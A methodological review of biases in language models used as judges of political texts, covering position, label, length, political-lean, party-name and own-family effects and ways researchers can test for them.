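A judge can have no overall position bias and still change many verdicts when the answers are swapped. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had twelve judges compare 2,205 pairs of chatbot answers in seven languages, in both orders. Their position score runs from -1 (always picks the second answer) to +1 (always picks the first). DeepSeek-V3 scored +0.01 but kept only 78% of its verdicts after a swap. Some of its changes favoured the first answer and some the second, so they cancelled out in the average. The share of changed verdicts is therefore worth reporting alongside b.

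The average position score was +0.14, and 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same when the answers were swapped. Seven of the judges, mostly small models or models from 2024, scored between +0.13 and +0.48. The other five, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between -0.07 and +0.01. The average score was higher when the judges compared relevance (+0.20) than when they compared how natural the answers sounded (+0.06).

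Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found a similar spread among 21 judges on MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot answers that people have compared in pairs. They measured position bias as the distance between the first answer's share of wins and one half. The bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Newer models weren't always less biased, since GPT-5.4 had a bias of 0.083 and the older GPT-4o one of 0.045. Rerunning a prompt won't reveal position bias, because Qwen 3 8B was also the most consistent judge when it saw the same pairs again in the same order, with a reliability of 0.992.

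Soumik reports much smaller values, at most 0.04 for all five judges. But in that test each judge saw two identical answers and could declare a tie, so it only had to notice that the answers were the same to pass. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed, yet had a bias of 0.125 in the audit by Norman and colleagues, where the answers differed. Political texts in a real study will also differ, so the MT-Bench figure is more relevant.

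### Answer labels and neighbouring texts

A judge may also favour an answer because of the letter that labels it. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Your LLM Judge may be biased*, asked a small Llama 2 model whether snippets of film reviews were "(A) Negative" or "(B) Positive". It got all the positive snippets right but only 15% of the negative ones. This could have been a bias towards positive answers, the last option or the letter B. When they swapped the letters, the model tended to choose "(B) Negative", which ruled out a bias towards positive answers. When they listed B above A, it still tended to choose B, so the cause was the letter.

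Replacing the letters with P and N raised accuracy on negative snippets to 96% and lowered it on positive ones to 75%. This made the model a much better judge, though still an uneven one. The model is long out of date, but varying the order and the labels separately still works as a method. A judge with this bias, choosing between "(A) left" and "(B) right", would shift its ratings of a whole set of texts to the right. Swapping the texts in a pair wouldn't help, because the prompt contains only one text and the labels belong to the answers.

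Later models show a milder preference. Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* reports that eight models chose "Response B" over "Response A" about 61% of the time. Neutral labels such as "ID_123" reduced the preference by 4 to 7 percentage points. Much of the rest may be position bias, because Response B was also the second option. With one set of labels, telling the models to avoid position bias raised their preference for the second option by more than 5 points, so such instructions need testing.

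Order can matter even when the judge isn't comparing texts. Scoring twenty tweets in one prompt is cheaper than sending twenty prompts, but the model then computes each score from everything that came before it, including its own earlier scores. It might rate a moderate tweet as right-wing after a run of far-left ones, or it might keep giving similar scores. If the tweets are sorted by party, this effect, called carry-over, can change one party's scores more than another's.

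No published study seems to have measured carry-over between political texts. Padolsey found a related effect when models scored one text on several criteria in the same prompt. The average clarity score was about 3.5% lower when clarity came last, and one model gave an argument 5 out of 5 for clarity when it scored only clarity, but 4 when it also scored other criteria. Attia and Chudziak shuffled the parties in some of their prompts as a precaution, and cite a 2024 study by Gudiño and colleagues in which models' own political choices changed with the order of the options.

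The safest design is one text per prompt. If that is too expensive, shuffling the texts differently in each run turns a systematic error into noise. The housing rubric shows the preceding sentences as context, so their order can't be shuffled. A researcher can instead test for order effects by placing the same moderate sentence after a radical left-wing, a radical right-wing and a neutral sentence. If its meaning is clear without context, it should get the same score each time.

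### When a longer text really is more extreme

Verbosity bias is harder to isolate than position bias because longer texts often have more content. If one sentence in twenty makes an extreme demand, a text of 10 sentences has a 40% chance of containing at least one, and a text of 40 sentences has an 87% chance. A judge may therefore give longer texts higher extremity scores because they contain more extreme demands. It has a verbosity bias only if its scores change with length when the political positions in the text stay the same.

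Researchers can help tell these cases apart by padding a text with neutral filler, restating a claim it already makes, or cutting long texts to the length of short ones. The leaflet from the beginning illustrates each edit. Its complaint scored -2, its demand -4, and its line about the council meeting took no position.

| Version of the leaflet | Score for the whole text should | Average, neutral lines left out | Average, neutral lines scored 0 |
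|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | -3.0 | -2.0 |
| Three more neutral lines | stay the same | -3.0 | -1.0 |
| Demand restated twice | stay the same | -3.5 | -2.8 |
| Cut to the first sentence | become milder | -2.0 | -2.0 |

The cleanest way to test whether length affects a judge that scores whole texts is to pad a text with filler. The filler has to match the text's subject and style, and coders should confirm that it takes no position. A sentence like "The hall has seats for eighty people" works, but "Many residents are worried about housing" could be read as taking a side.

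Restating the leaflet's demand tests whether the judge mistakes insistence for extremity. The new sentences must not strengthen the claim, so "every empty house" can't become "every house". This edit also shows a weakness of averaging sentence scores, because the leaflet's average moves from -3 to -3.5 even though the judge has scored every sentence correctly.

Cutting is the easiest edit to apply to real texts, but its effect on scores is the hardest to interpret because it also removes content. Cutting the leaflet to its first sentence, for example, removes its demand. Researchers can reduce this problem by taking several excerpts from different parts of each text and having coders score both the excerpts and the full versions. If the coders' scores fall as much as the judge's, the judge was responding to content rather than length.

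The table also shows why length can move the scores from two methods in opposite directions. Suppose a speech makes one demand, rated +4, and a longer version adds four sentences of supporting argument, each rated +1. The sentence average falls from 4 to 1.6. A judge scoring the whole speech should still give it 4, but might give it 5 if it treats a larger amount of right-wing argument as a stronger position. The choice of method could therefore determine whether a party that publishes slogans is rated more or less extreme than one that publishes long manifestos.

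It is tempting to correct for this with another term in the pairwise model:

logit P(first chosen) = z₁ - z₂ + b + c(L₁ - L₂)

L₁ and L₂ are the lengths of the texts, and c is the effect of extra length. If a researcher estimates c from ordinary texts, the estimate includes the real tendency of longer texts to contain more extreme claims, so the correction removes this real difference too. Estimating c from padded pairs avoids the problem.

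### Three studies of length in 2026

In the three studies below, the judge picked the better of two chatbot answers, and none of the comparisons was about politics. A longer answer can be better because it is more complete.

Soumik's study came closest to the padding test. It used 50 pairs of a short answer, averaging 64 words, and an expanded version, averaging 178 words, that was meant to add no new facts. Another 25 pairs set a full answer beside the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. A judge that favors length alone would prefer the longer answer in both sets, while one that responds to content should prefer it only in the second, where the longer answer contains more information.

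All five judges chose the full answer over the cut one in 88% to 100% of cases. They differed on the padded pairs, where the longer answer's share of wins minus the shorter answer's was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but -0.04 for GPT-4o and -0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. With 50 pairs, -0.12 means the shorter answer won six more times than the longer one, which could be chance.

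The padding also failed in 16 of the 50 pairs, where the expanded version written by Gemini 2.5 Flash was shorter than the original. Soumik counted whichever text was longer as the "longer" answer, so in those pairs it was the original.

A more careful prompt didn't remove verbosity bias. Combining a swap with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning changed GPT-4o's score from -0.04 to +0.28 and Claude Sonnet 4's from -0.12 to +0.14. The same prompt improved most judges' agreement with people, so a judge can agree better with people and still have verbosity bias.

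Norman and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They correlated the difference in length between two MT-Bench answers with the judge's verdict, and the correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They tested all five of Soumik's models, so newer models can't explain the contrast.

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer in padded pairs (Soumik) | Correlation between length and verdict (Norman and colleagues) |
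|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | -0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | -0.12 | 0.0035 |

The two measures differ because a correlation over ordinary answers mixes any preference for length with everything else that varies between the answers. If the longer answers in a set are often worse for other reasons, a judge can favor length and still show no correlation. It is also odd that the correlations for 21 judges all stayed below 0.011, since random verdicts on MT-Bench's 2,391 pairs would typically produce correlations of 0.01 to 0.02, positive or negative. Norman and colleagues warn against applying the result to other rubrics and tasks. They also switched off or limited the reasoning of the models that normally reason before answering.

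Mikhailov and colleagues compared the judges' preference for longer answers with people's. Across all languages and criteria, the judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time and people 60.2%, and ten of the twelve judges favoured length more than people did. For overall quality, the gap between judges and people was close to zero when the answers differed in length by less than a quarter, and 9.1 percentage points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. Comparing judges with people accounts for longer answers often being better, which a plain correlation doesn't. But the answers still differed in content as well as length, and the researchers say they can't separate the two. Only one person labelled each pair, and a second person then reviewed the label.

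Soumik's design is the best one for an extremity study to follow, despite its small sample, because it comes closest to changing length alone. Its numbers don't apply to extremity ratings, however, because filler may raise a quality rating by making a text look thorough but lower an extremity rating by making a radical text sound measured. All three studies also used pairwise comparison, so they don't show how length affects ratings when the judge scores one text at a time.

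There appears to be no published test of verbosity bias in scores for political lean or extremity. A researcher could run one inexpensively by taking 50 left-wing and 50 right-wing texts, adding neutral filler until each is twice as long, and scoring both versions in separate prompts. If the changes in score have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average change on each side has a standard error of 0.14 points, which is small enough to detect a shift of half a point. The two sides need separate averages because filler that pulls every text towards the centre would raise left-wing scores and lower right-wing ones, leaving the average change over all 100 texts close to zero.

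## The judge's own political lean and its reaction to party labels

"Political bias" can mean the opinions a model states, where it puts the centre when it scores someone else's text, or how its score changes when the text names a party or a source. Most language models that researchers have tested answer political questions to the left of the average voter, as Aldahoul and colleagues found with US survey questions, but this alone doesn't show that they are biased as judges in either of the other two senses.

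A model's answers might favour rent control even though its rating of a rent freeze matches that of trained coders. Another model might decline to state any opinion but score a sentence differently when it includes a far-right party's name. An opinion questionnaire can't detect either behaviour, so a judge needs separate tests of whether its ratings match those of trained coders and whether party names change them.

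### How a shifted centre distorts extremity

Suppose a judge's zero lies d points to the left of the coders' zero. Every text then looks d points further right than it is. If s is the coders' signed score,

judged extremity = |s + d|

With d = 1, texts at -3 and +3 get 2 and 4, but their average is still 3, so a corpus with equal numbers of both shows no error. If every text lies more than d points from the centre, the general result is

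judged mean = true mean + d × (share of right-wing texts - share of left-wing texts)

The error therefore changes whenever the mix of texts changes. Take a parliament in which every speech belongs at -3 or +3, and an election that turns a large left-wing majority into a right-wing one:

| | Speeches at -3 | Speeches at +3 | True mean extremity | Judged mean extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 20% | 3.0 | 2.4 |
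| After | 20% | 80% | 3.0 | 3.6 |

A researcher who trusted the judge would report that extremity had risen by half, although no speech was more radical than before. If the judge's zero lay to the right instead, parliament would appear to have become less extreme. Reporting the two sides separately prevents this mistake, because the judged averages stay at 2 for the left and 4 for the right, but the right still wrongly appears twice as extreme as the left.

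Balancing left and right texts also doesn't remove the bias near the centre. When d = 1, the judge scores texts at -0.5 and +0.5 as 0.5 and 1.5, which doubles their average extremity from 0.5 to 1. If the true scores average 0, the judged mean extremity is always at least d, however moderate the texts are.

The line used to measure compression, judge = a + b × coders, also shows where the judge's zero falls on the coders' scale. The judge gives a 0 where the coders' score is -a/b, so if the intercept a and the slope b are both 0.8, the judge's zero is at -1 on the coders' scale.

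### What raters' own attitudes do to their scores

Research on people suggests that a rater's attitude affects their ratings of some texts more than others. In experiments published in 1952 and 1953, the psychologists Carl Hovland and Muzafer Sherif had 300 US college students, about a third of them Black, sort 114 statements by how favourable they were to the social position of Black Americans. Sherif's *Some Needed Concepts in the Study of Social Attitudes* reports that students with strong views put a disproportionate number of statements in the end categories, especially at the end opposite to their own position. Their views mainly affected where they put middling statements, rather than those that took a sharp position. Students with moderate views spread the statements more evenly.

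The students also sorted the statements into as many categories as they liked. Those who had clustered statements at the ends of the 11-point scale now used only three or four categories, so carelessness with a long scale is unlikely to explain their earlier ratings.

On a left-right scale, this pattern would make a committed left-wing rater place neutral texts too far to the right but place a call to abolish all taxes where other raters do. Suppose three texts belong at -4, 0 and +4, and the rater moves only the neutral one, to +2. That change alone raises mean extremity, the average distance from 0, from 2.7 to 3.3.

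People who rate news articles show something similar. *Fair and Balanced* (Budak, Goel and Rao, 2016) had 749 online workers rate 10,502 political articles from 15 US news outlets. Workers rated how positive or negative each article was towards Democrats and, separately, towards Republicans. The researchers combined these ratings into a score from -1 (favours the left) to +1 (favours the right). Two workers read each article, but only one saw the outlet's name, so the researchers could check whether the name influenced the ratings.

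In *EVINCE*, Chang (2024) later compared Democratic and Republican workers' ratings of articles from this collection about political scandals. Each group rated coverage of its own party's scandals about one step more negative on the five-point scale than the other group did. Like Sherif's students, the workers saw doubtful material as hostile to their side. But the original study had paired readers by whether they saw the outlet's name, not by party, so it wasn't designed for this comparison.

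Raters' own politics don't always have a detectable effect on their ratings. *DpgMedia2019* (Yeh, Loni and colleagues, 2019) asked Dutch newspaper subscribers how partisan articles were and what their own political leanings were. Those who called themselves extreme right marked fewer articles as partisan, but they supplied only 0.14% of the answers. The researchers found no significant overall difference between the groups and did not adjust the ratings. Agreement between raters was poor (an alpha of 0.18), so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

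### Judges with different leans

In *Ideology as a Problem*, Xia, Tang and Li (2026) had Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from 2024, label tweets on twelve subjects as left, centre or right. They report that it chose "left" almost regardless of what the human coders had chosen, even for a tweet that called for stronger border control. A left-leaning model that behaved like a politically committed person would make the opposite error and push doubtful texts to the right.

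The collapse can't have been complete across all the subjects, because a judge that always answers "left" can't get a macro-F1 above 0.33, and Qwen's was 0.37. Still, the case shows that opinions and judgments are only loosely connected. On the two subjects that the researchers plotted, the model's internal activations put left, centre and right tweets roughly in order, so much of the information was present but was lost in the final step, when the model chose a label. A small correction to that step, trained on a fifth of the human-coded tweets, raised accuracy from 45% to 66%. One possible cause is a non-political preference for the word "left" as an answer, like the preference for the letter B in the film review test.

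Khetan and Khetan (2026) deliberately chose judges with different political leans for *PoliticsBench*, a benchmark that takes a language model through role-play scenarios, such as a dispute over a workplace union. The judges rate its answers from 0 to 20 on ten values, five of which the researchers class as liberal and five as conservative. The weighted result runs from -100 (right) to +100 (left).

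The judges were Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In early trials of the benchmark, these had been the rightmost, the leftmost and a fairly central model. They nevertheless agreed closely as judges, with weighted kappas from 0.84 to 0.91. In a calibration test, each of them scored one clearly left-wing answer, one balanced answer and one clearly right-wing answer:

| Control answer | Average score | Standard deviation across judges | Distance from the balanced answer |
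|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing | +50.1 | 7.8 | 34.6 |
| Balanced | +15.5 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Right-wing | -62.3 | 10.6 | 77.8 |

The three judges gave the balanced answer nearly the same score, so whatever put it at +15.5 affected all of them. This is some evidence that a model's own lean is a poor predictor of where it puts the centre, although the judges' leans may not have been very different. In the final results, the GPT and Claude models that took the test were less than five points apart. Grok's score is -22.7 in the paper's text but -7.8 in a table, and the researchers couldn't distinguish its lean from zero.

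The right-wing answer is more than twice as far from the balanced answer as the left-wing one is. Khetan and Khetan conclude that the models strongly penalize right-wing answers, but three unmatched texts can't establish this. Nobody had checked that the two partisan answers were equally extreme, and the right-wing one may simply have been more radical. The balanced answer may also have leaned a little to the left. If it had scored -6.1, both distances would have been 56.2, so the size of the asymmetry depends heavily on how one person wrote the balanced answer.

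The rubric may also have contributed. It seems to count nuanced pragmatism as a liberal value and moral certainty as a conservative one. A balanced answer is likely to sound more pragmatic than certain, so it would score left of zero even with a fair judge.

The audit in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* faced a similar problem, because one of its judges, Grok 4, is from the model family that writes Grokipedia. The researchers added Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5, which earlier studies had described as leaning in different ways. Each judge rated articles about politicians from -2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). The researchers took the politicians' ideology from experts' codings of their parties. If a language model had supplied it, the bias under study could have affected both the article ratings and the measure of ideology.

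For the main comparison, the researchers subtracted each judge's rating of the Grokipedia article from its rating of the Wikipedia article about the same politician. Suppose a judge adds c to every rating and a further k whenever the politician is right-wing. Then

(W + c + k) - (G + c + k) = W - G

where W and G are the ratings that an unbiased judge would give. General leniency and a reaction to the politician both disappear, as long as they are the same for both articles. On this measure, Grokipedia was more favourable than Wikipedia to economically right-wing politicians, by 0.23 points for each standard deviation on the economic scale.

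The researchers also analysed each encyclopedia separately, but there they could correct only for c, the constant they gave each judge. They assumed that a politician's ideology affected all four judges' ratings equally, so a judge that rated right-wing politicians more harshly would have distorted the result. Estimating the effect of ideology separately for each judge would have shown whether any judge did this.

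The judges differed most in strictness. Claude called 25% of the articles neutral and DeepSeek called 87% neutral. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.40, although 88% of the ratings were within a point of each other. All four judges found more bias in Grokipedia, but the gap in average folded ratings was 0.24 points for Claude and 0.04 for Grok, so the choice of judge changed the size of the finding about sixfold but not its direction. The average across judges isn't necessarily the right figure, and no human coders rated the articles for comparison.

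### What happens when the text names a party

A party's name can change how people read a sentence. In 2018 the political scientists Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik and Thomas Meyer took 200 statements about immigration from Austrian manifestos, removed all references to parties, and either inserted the name of a randomly chosen party or left the statement without one. The same promise of "a modern and objective immigration policy" could therefore be attributed to the Greens or to the far-right Freedom Party. Ten coders marked each statement as positive towards immigration, negative, or neutral or unclear. They were more likely to mark a statement as positive when it carried the Greens' name and as negative when it carried the Freedom Party's. The names of the two centrist parties had no detectable effect.

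Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, repeated the study with two GPT and two Llama models, all from 2024 or earlier. The figures below come from the version they published as *LLMs as annotators* (2025). Each model labelled every statement with each of the four party names and without any. Compared with no name, the probability of each label changed by this many percentage points:

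| Party named | Positive label | Negative label |
|---|---|---|
| Greens | +13.9 | -10.9 |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | +6.7 | -5.6 |
| Freedom Party (far right) | -15.9 | +17.2 |

The name of the centre-right People's Party also made labels more negative, but by less. The names had the most effect when the text itself contained few cues. When GPT-4o had called a statement neutral, adding the Social Democrats' name turned 18% of those labels positive and none negative. Human coders' labels changed about equally often in both directions, as one would expect from noise.

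Telling the models to ignore the party didn't remove the effect. Asking them to answer as an average citizen, or one who knows little about politics, seemed to make it slightly stronger. So an instruction like the housing rubric's "Ignore praise or criticism of parties and politicians" may not be enough on its own.

By contrast, the researchers found no systematic difference between the parties with 200 statements on less divisive subjects. This fits their explanation that the models rely on a party's name when its position on the subject is well known. A judge that shows no party bias on one subject can therefore still show it on another.

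Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that party names influenced the models more than people. This is plausible, but the size of the difference is uncertain. In the 2024 version, the Greens' name raised the probability of a positive label by 22 points for people and 46 for models when both analyses allowed for differences between statements. Without that allowance, the figure for models is 13.9, as shown in the table. Models also answer more consistently than people, and in this kind of analysis the same shift produces a larger coefficient when there is less noise. The human study was too small to rule out a modest effect for the centrist parties.

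The outcome in these experiments was the direction of a statement, not its extremity. If a party's name moves left-right scores in the same way, though, the consequences differ from those of a shifted centre. With k for the effect of the name,

judged score = s + d + k

A shifted centre adds the same shift d to every text's score, so its effect on mean extremity can cancel between left and right. A party's name moves the score towards the party's reputation, so the shift k is negative for a far-left party and positive for a far-right one. If each name moves scores by one point, a far-left text at -3 becomes -4, a far-right text at +3 becomes +4, and mean extremity rises from 3 to 4. Differences between texts from the same party may also shrink, because part of a mild promise's score comes from the party's name.

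A source's nationality can have an even larger effect, but it is harder to predict. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. In one condition the prompt gave no author, and in others it attributed the statement to a person, to a person from China, France or the United States, or to a language model.

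When no author was named, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of rater and writer. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered it for all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest drop, at 6.2 percentage points. On international politics, its agreement fell by 24 points, compared with 14 for Grok 2 and 3 for OpenAI's o3-mini. The average over all topics therefore understates how large the effect can be on a single topic. The effect also varied within international politics. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed very slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese people.

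DeepSeek gave a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 85% agreement when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". In its reasoning, DeepSeek wrote that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. It marked down a clear statement because it conflicted with the view it associated with the speaker's nationality, whereas the Austrian labels had shifted the models' judgments of unclear statements towards the views they associated with the party.

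An extremity judge might score a Green politician's call for closed borders as milder because Greens usually welcome immigrants, or as more extreme because the demand is so unusual for a Green. The experiment can't settle which is more likely, because it measured agreement rather than extremity and varied the author's nationality, not their party. It does show that a few words about the author can outweigh everything in the text.

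### Mirrored texts, hidden names and swapped labels

A researcher can locate a judge's centre with pairs of mirrored texts, in which one text is as far left as the other is right. For housing, one text might read "Freeze every rent in the country" and the other "Lift every limit on rents". The two should have the same length, tone and style, since the judge may react to those as well.

A panel of trained coders, half from the left and half from the right, should decide whether the two texts are equally extreme. A pair qualifies if the panel's average scores for the two texts are equally far from zero.

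If L and R are the judge's scores for the left-wing and right-wing texts, then

shift = (L + R) / 2

spread = (R - L) / 2

A fair judge has a shift of 0 and a spread equal to the coders' distance. A single pair can't distinguish a misplaced centre from compression on one side, but pairs at several distances can:

| Coders' scores | Judge whose zero is 1 point too far left | Shift | Judge that halves left-wing scores | Shift |
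|---|---|---|---|---|
| -1 and +1 | 0 and +2 | +1 | -0.5 and +1 | +0.25 |
| -2 and +2 | -1 and +3 | +1 | -1 and +2 | +0.5 |
| -4 and +4 | -3 and +5 | +1 | -2 and +4 | +1 |

A misplaced centre produces the same shift at every distance, while one-sided compression produces a shift that grows with distance. A judge that behaved like Sherif's students would show a large shift for mild pairs and almost none for radical ones. If the shift varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 1 point, using 25 pairs at each distance gives a standard error of 0.2 points for the mean shift.

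No published study seems to have tested political judges with mirrored pairs that coders had matched in this way. The three control texts in *PoliticsBench* come closest, but coders had not matched them.

A researcher can measure how much names affect the scores in the study's own texts by having the judge score each text twice, once as written and once with neutral words such as "our party" in place of the names of parties, politicians and news outlets. But names can carry content. "Repeal Obamacare" is a policy demand, and replacing the name with "the law" destroys it, so coders should check that the edited text still makes the same demand. The judge may also recognise the author even when the name is hidden, particularly if the text is a famous speech.

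Swapping labels avoids the first difficulty because the rest of the text stays the same. The judge scores each text without a label and then with each party's name, and the average change from the unlabelled score is that party's k. Adding an invented party is useful because a judge may react to any name. In the Austrian statements on less divisive subjects, naming any party led GPT-3.5 to give more negative labels and GPT-4o to give fewer.

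Tests that swap party labels should use texts that any of the parties could plausibly have written. If "We Greens will deport every asylum seeker" gets an odd score, the judge may have taken it for satire or a misquotation. Results should also be reported by subject, since an average over many subjects can hide a large effect on a few.

### Giving the judge a political persona

Some researchers try to offset a judge's lean by giving it several political identities. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, studied Chirper.ai, a social network whose users are all language models. They had GPT-4o mini label each of 168,591 posts three times, answering as a liberal, a conservative and a moderate, and took the majority label. Two people decided the label when all three answers differed. In total, 42,627 posts were labeled liberal, 16,548 conservative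 and 7,106 moderate, and the rest were unrelated to politics.

The study's main results don't include a comparison with the same model without a persona, so they can't show whether the method reduced bias. There is also reason to doubt that it would. Suppose the model places every text 1 point too far to the right, and the liberal and conservative personas move its scores by 2 points in opposite directions. Those two personas then give a neutral text +3 and -1, and the moderate persona gives it +1. The average is +1, the same error the model started with.

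A majority vote has the same weakness. If the moderate persona's answer always falls between the other two, any label that wins two of the three votes must be the moderate persona's. The vote then reproduces that persona's answers, except where the people step in. The underlying model's lean remains even though the opposite personas cancel each other out.

Personas would help if they made the judge read a text more as actual liberals and conservatives do. That needs checking against coders from both groups, because a persona may only reproduce a stereotype. Xia and colleagues cite earlier work that found persona prompts brittle for this reason. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* selects its most extreme personas with a political questionnaire, which can't show where a persona places the political centre when judging someone else's text.

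Personas are more useful for finding texts whose score depends on the reader's viewpoint. If all three personas give a text the same score, a researcher has less reason to worry about it. Human coders should read the texts whose scores are far apart.

### When the label is legitimate evidence

One objection to hiding party names is that the names can make scores more accurate. Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants." This probably means better support if it comes from a party that wants to help immigrants, and deportations if it comes from a party that wants fewer of them. Ignoring the party doesn't make a reader neutral, because it removes information that helps interpret the sentence.

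The objection is sound if the aim is to find out what the author wants. A judge meant to reproduce expert surveys of parties, for example, needs to be told which party it is scoring. If the aim is to measure what the text proposes, a judge that assigns a definite position to the unclear sentence is adding one that the text doesn't take.

Party labels also make studies that compare parties circular. Suppose two parties publish the same vague sentence, and the judge scores it -2 under one name and +2 under the other. Since the texts are identical, the four-point difference comes from the judge's prior associations with the parties. These associations would also hide real change. If a far-right party moderated its programme, a judge that relied on the party's name would still score it as far right, and the researcher would miss the change they wanted to detect.

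A source label is more useful to a judge when the source's articles have similar slants. Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, measured the slant of about a million articles from some 100 US news outlets and found that 70% of the variation was between articles from the same outlet. From the label alone, even a judge that knew every outlet's exact average slant could account for only the other 30%, a correlation of about 0.55 with the slant of individual articles. A fine-tuned language model measured the slant, and its random errors count as variation within outlets, so labels may be somewhat more useful than these figures suggest.

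A prompt can leave out the author's name because, unlike the country and the year, it doesn't help define the reference point. A researcher who thinks the name is needed to understand the text can score every text with and without it. The scores without names measure what the texts propose, and the difference between the two sets shows how much of a finding comes from the judge's expectations about the authors.

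## Judging text from the judge's own model family

When the texts being rated come from chatbots, the judge may be scoring its own output or that of a closely related model. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share much of their design and training, such as the GPT or Claude models. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text from its own family more than other judges do, which means higher scores for quality and would presumably mean lower scores for extremity.

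Each of the three judges in *PoliticsBench* came from the same family as one of the eight models tested. Khetan and Khetan acknowledge the conflict for Claude and report only averages over the judges. Averaging cuts each judge's own-family effect to a third, while the other five models' scores have no such effect.

### Why a raw gap proves nothing

A judge may score its own family's texts as milder than other texts because they are milder. The same problem arises when judges rate quality. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written them. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above 99.4% of the competing ones, but this may partly reflect quality, since the panel as a whole also ranked its answers first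 by a wide margin. Qwen 3.8 27B preferred its own answer in only 18.8% of comparisons, yet it ranked its answers higher than the other judges did.

When several judges score the same texts, differences in their scores can't come from differences between the texts, but they can come from some judges being stricter than others. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked them 2.22 places higher than the other judges did. It probably gave low scores to every model's answers.

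A table with two judges and two families deals with both problems. Suppose these are average extremity scores:

| | Texts from family A | Texts from family B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Judge B | 3.8 | 3.6 |

Judge A rates the A-texts 1.0 point milder than the B-texts, and judge B rates them 0.2 points more extreme. The difference between these two comparisons is called the interaction:

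(3.0 - 4.0) - (3.8 - 3.6) = -1.2

A judge's general strictness cancels within its row, and a real difference between the families' texts cancels between the rows. If f_A is the amount judge A adds to its own family's scores and f_B the amount judge B adds to its own, what remains is f_A + f_B. The two own-family effects therefore sum to -1.2, but the table can't show how much belongs to each judge. All of these divisions produce the same four averages:

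| Judge A's own-family effect | Judge B's own-family effect | A-texts compared with B-texts, without these effects |
|---|---|---|
| -1.2 | 0 | 0.2 points more extreme |
| -0.6 | -0.6 | 0.4 points milder |
| 0 | -1.2 | 1.0 point milder |

So the table doesn't even settle which family writes the more extreme texts.

Texts from a third source, such as human writers, make it possible to split the sum of the two judges' own-family effects into one effect for each judge. Suppose judge A gives the human texts 3.5 and judge B gives them 3.9. If judge B is equally harsh toward every source, it would score A-texts and B-texts 0.4 points higher than judge A does if there were no own-family effects. On A-texts, judge B actually scores 0.8 points higher, so judge A's own-family effect is -0.4. On B-texts, judge B scores 0.4 points lower than judge A, so judge B's own-family effect is -0.8.

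The interaction can also be calculated from published results. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 judged explanations of the inner workings of language models. The Gemini judge scored descriptions by the Gemini-based system higher than the GPT judge did (0.67 against 0.60 out of 1), but it also scored those by the GPT-based system higher (0.58 against 0.48), so the interaction is -0.03. On a second measure, task accuracy, it is +0.11. The paper reports no consistent own-family advantage, which is fair for the two measures together, though the accuracy scores show some sign of one.

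### The same-family regression

With scores for single texts, a regression can separate the parts:

score = judge effect + source effect + b × coder rating + f × same family

The judge effect is the judge's general strictness. The source effect is anything in one family's texts that affects all judges' ratings but that the coders' ratings don't capture. The coder rating accounts for the position of each text, and b allows for compression. "Same family" is 1 if the judge and the writer are from the same family and 0 otherwise, so f is the own-family effect. Each judge needs a separate value of f because some judges may have the bias and others may not.

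With only two families, this regression has the same problem as the table. The researcher can leave out the source effect, but then the coders' ratings have to capture every real difference between the families' texts. Adding a third family is safer. Three judges and three families make nine combinations. In six of them the judge rates another family's text, and those six are enough to estimate the judge and source effects.

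For extremity, the regression is best fitted to signed scores first. Suppose family A's texts belong at -2 and family B's at +2, but judge A's zero lies 1 point to the left of the coders'. Judge A then scores the texts -1 and +3. Folding these scores gives 1 and 3, so judge A seems to strongly favour family A, although it moved every text 1 point to the right. In a regression on signed scores, the judge effect absorbs that shift and f is 0.

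### Studies of answer quality

In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) fitted a regression of this kind without the source effect. Nine models from four families answered 596 prompts, and the same models judged all 5,364 answers on qualities such as completeness and factual correctness. Three trained people also rated each answer. GPT and Claude judges gave their own families' answers higher scores than the human ratings justified, while Llama and Mistral judges didn't. Most scores were between 0.90 and 1, so a bonus of 0.02 was about as large as the difference between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

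The human ratings were noisy, with an average alpha of 0.28, so they don't account for all of the real difference in quality, and the same-family term can include what they miss. To check this, the researchers replaced the human ratings with those of judges from outside the family and got similar results. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the list of biased families is weak evidence about current ones.

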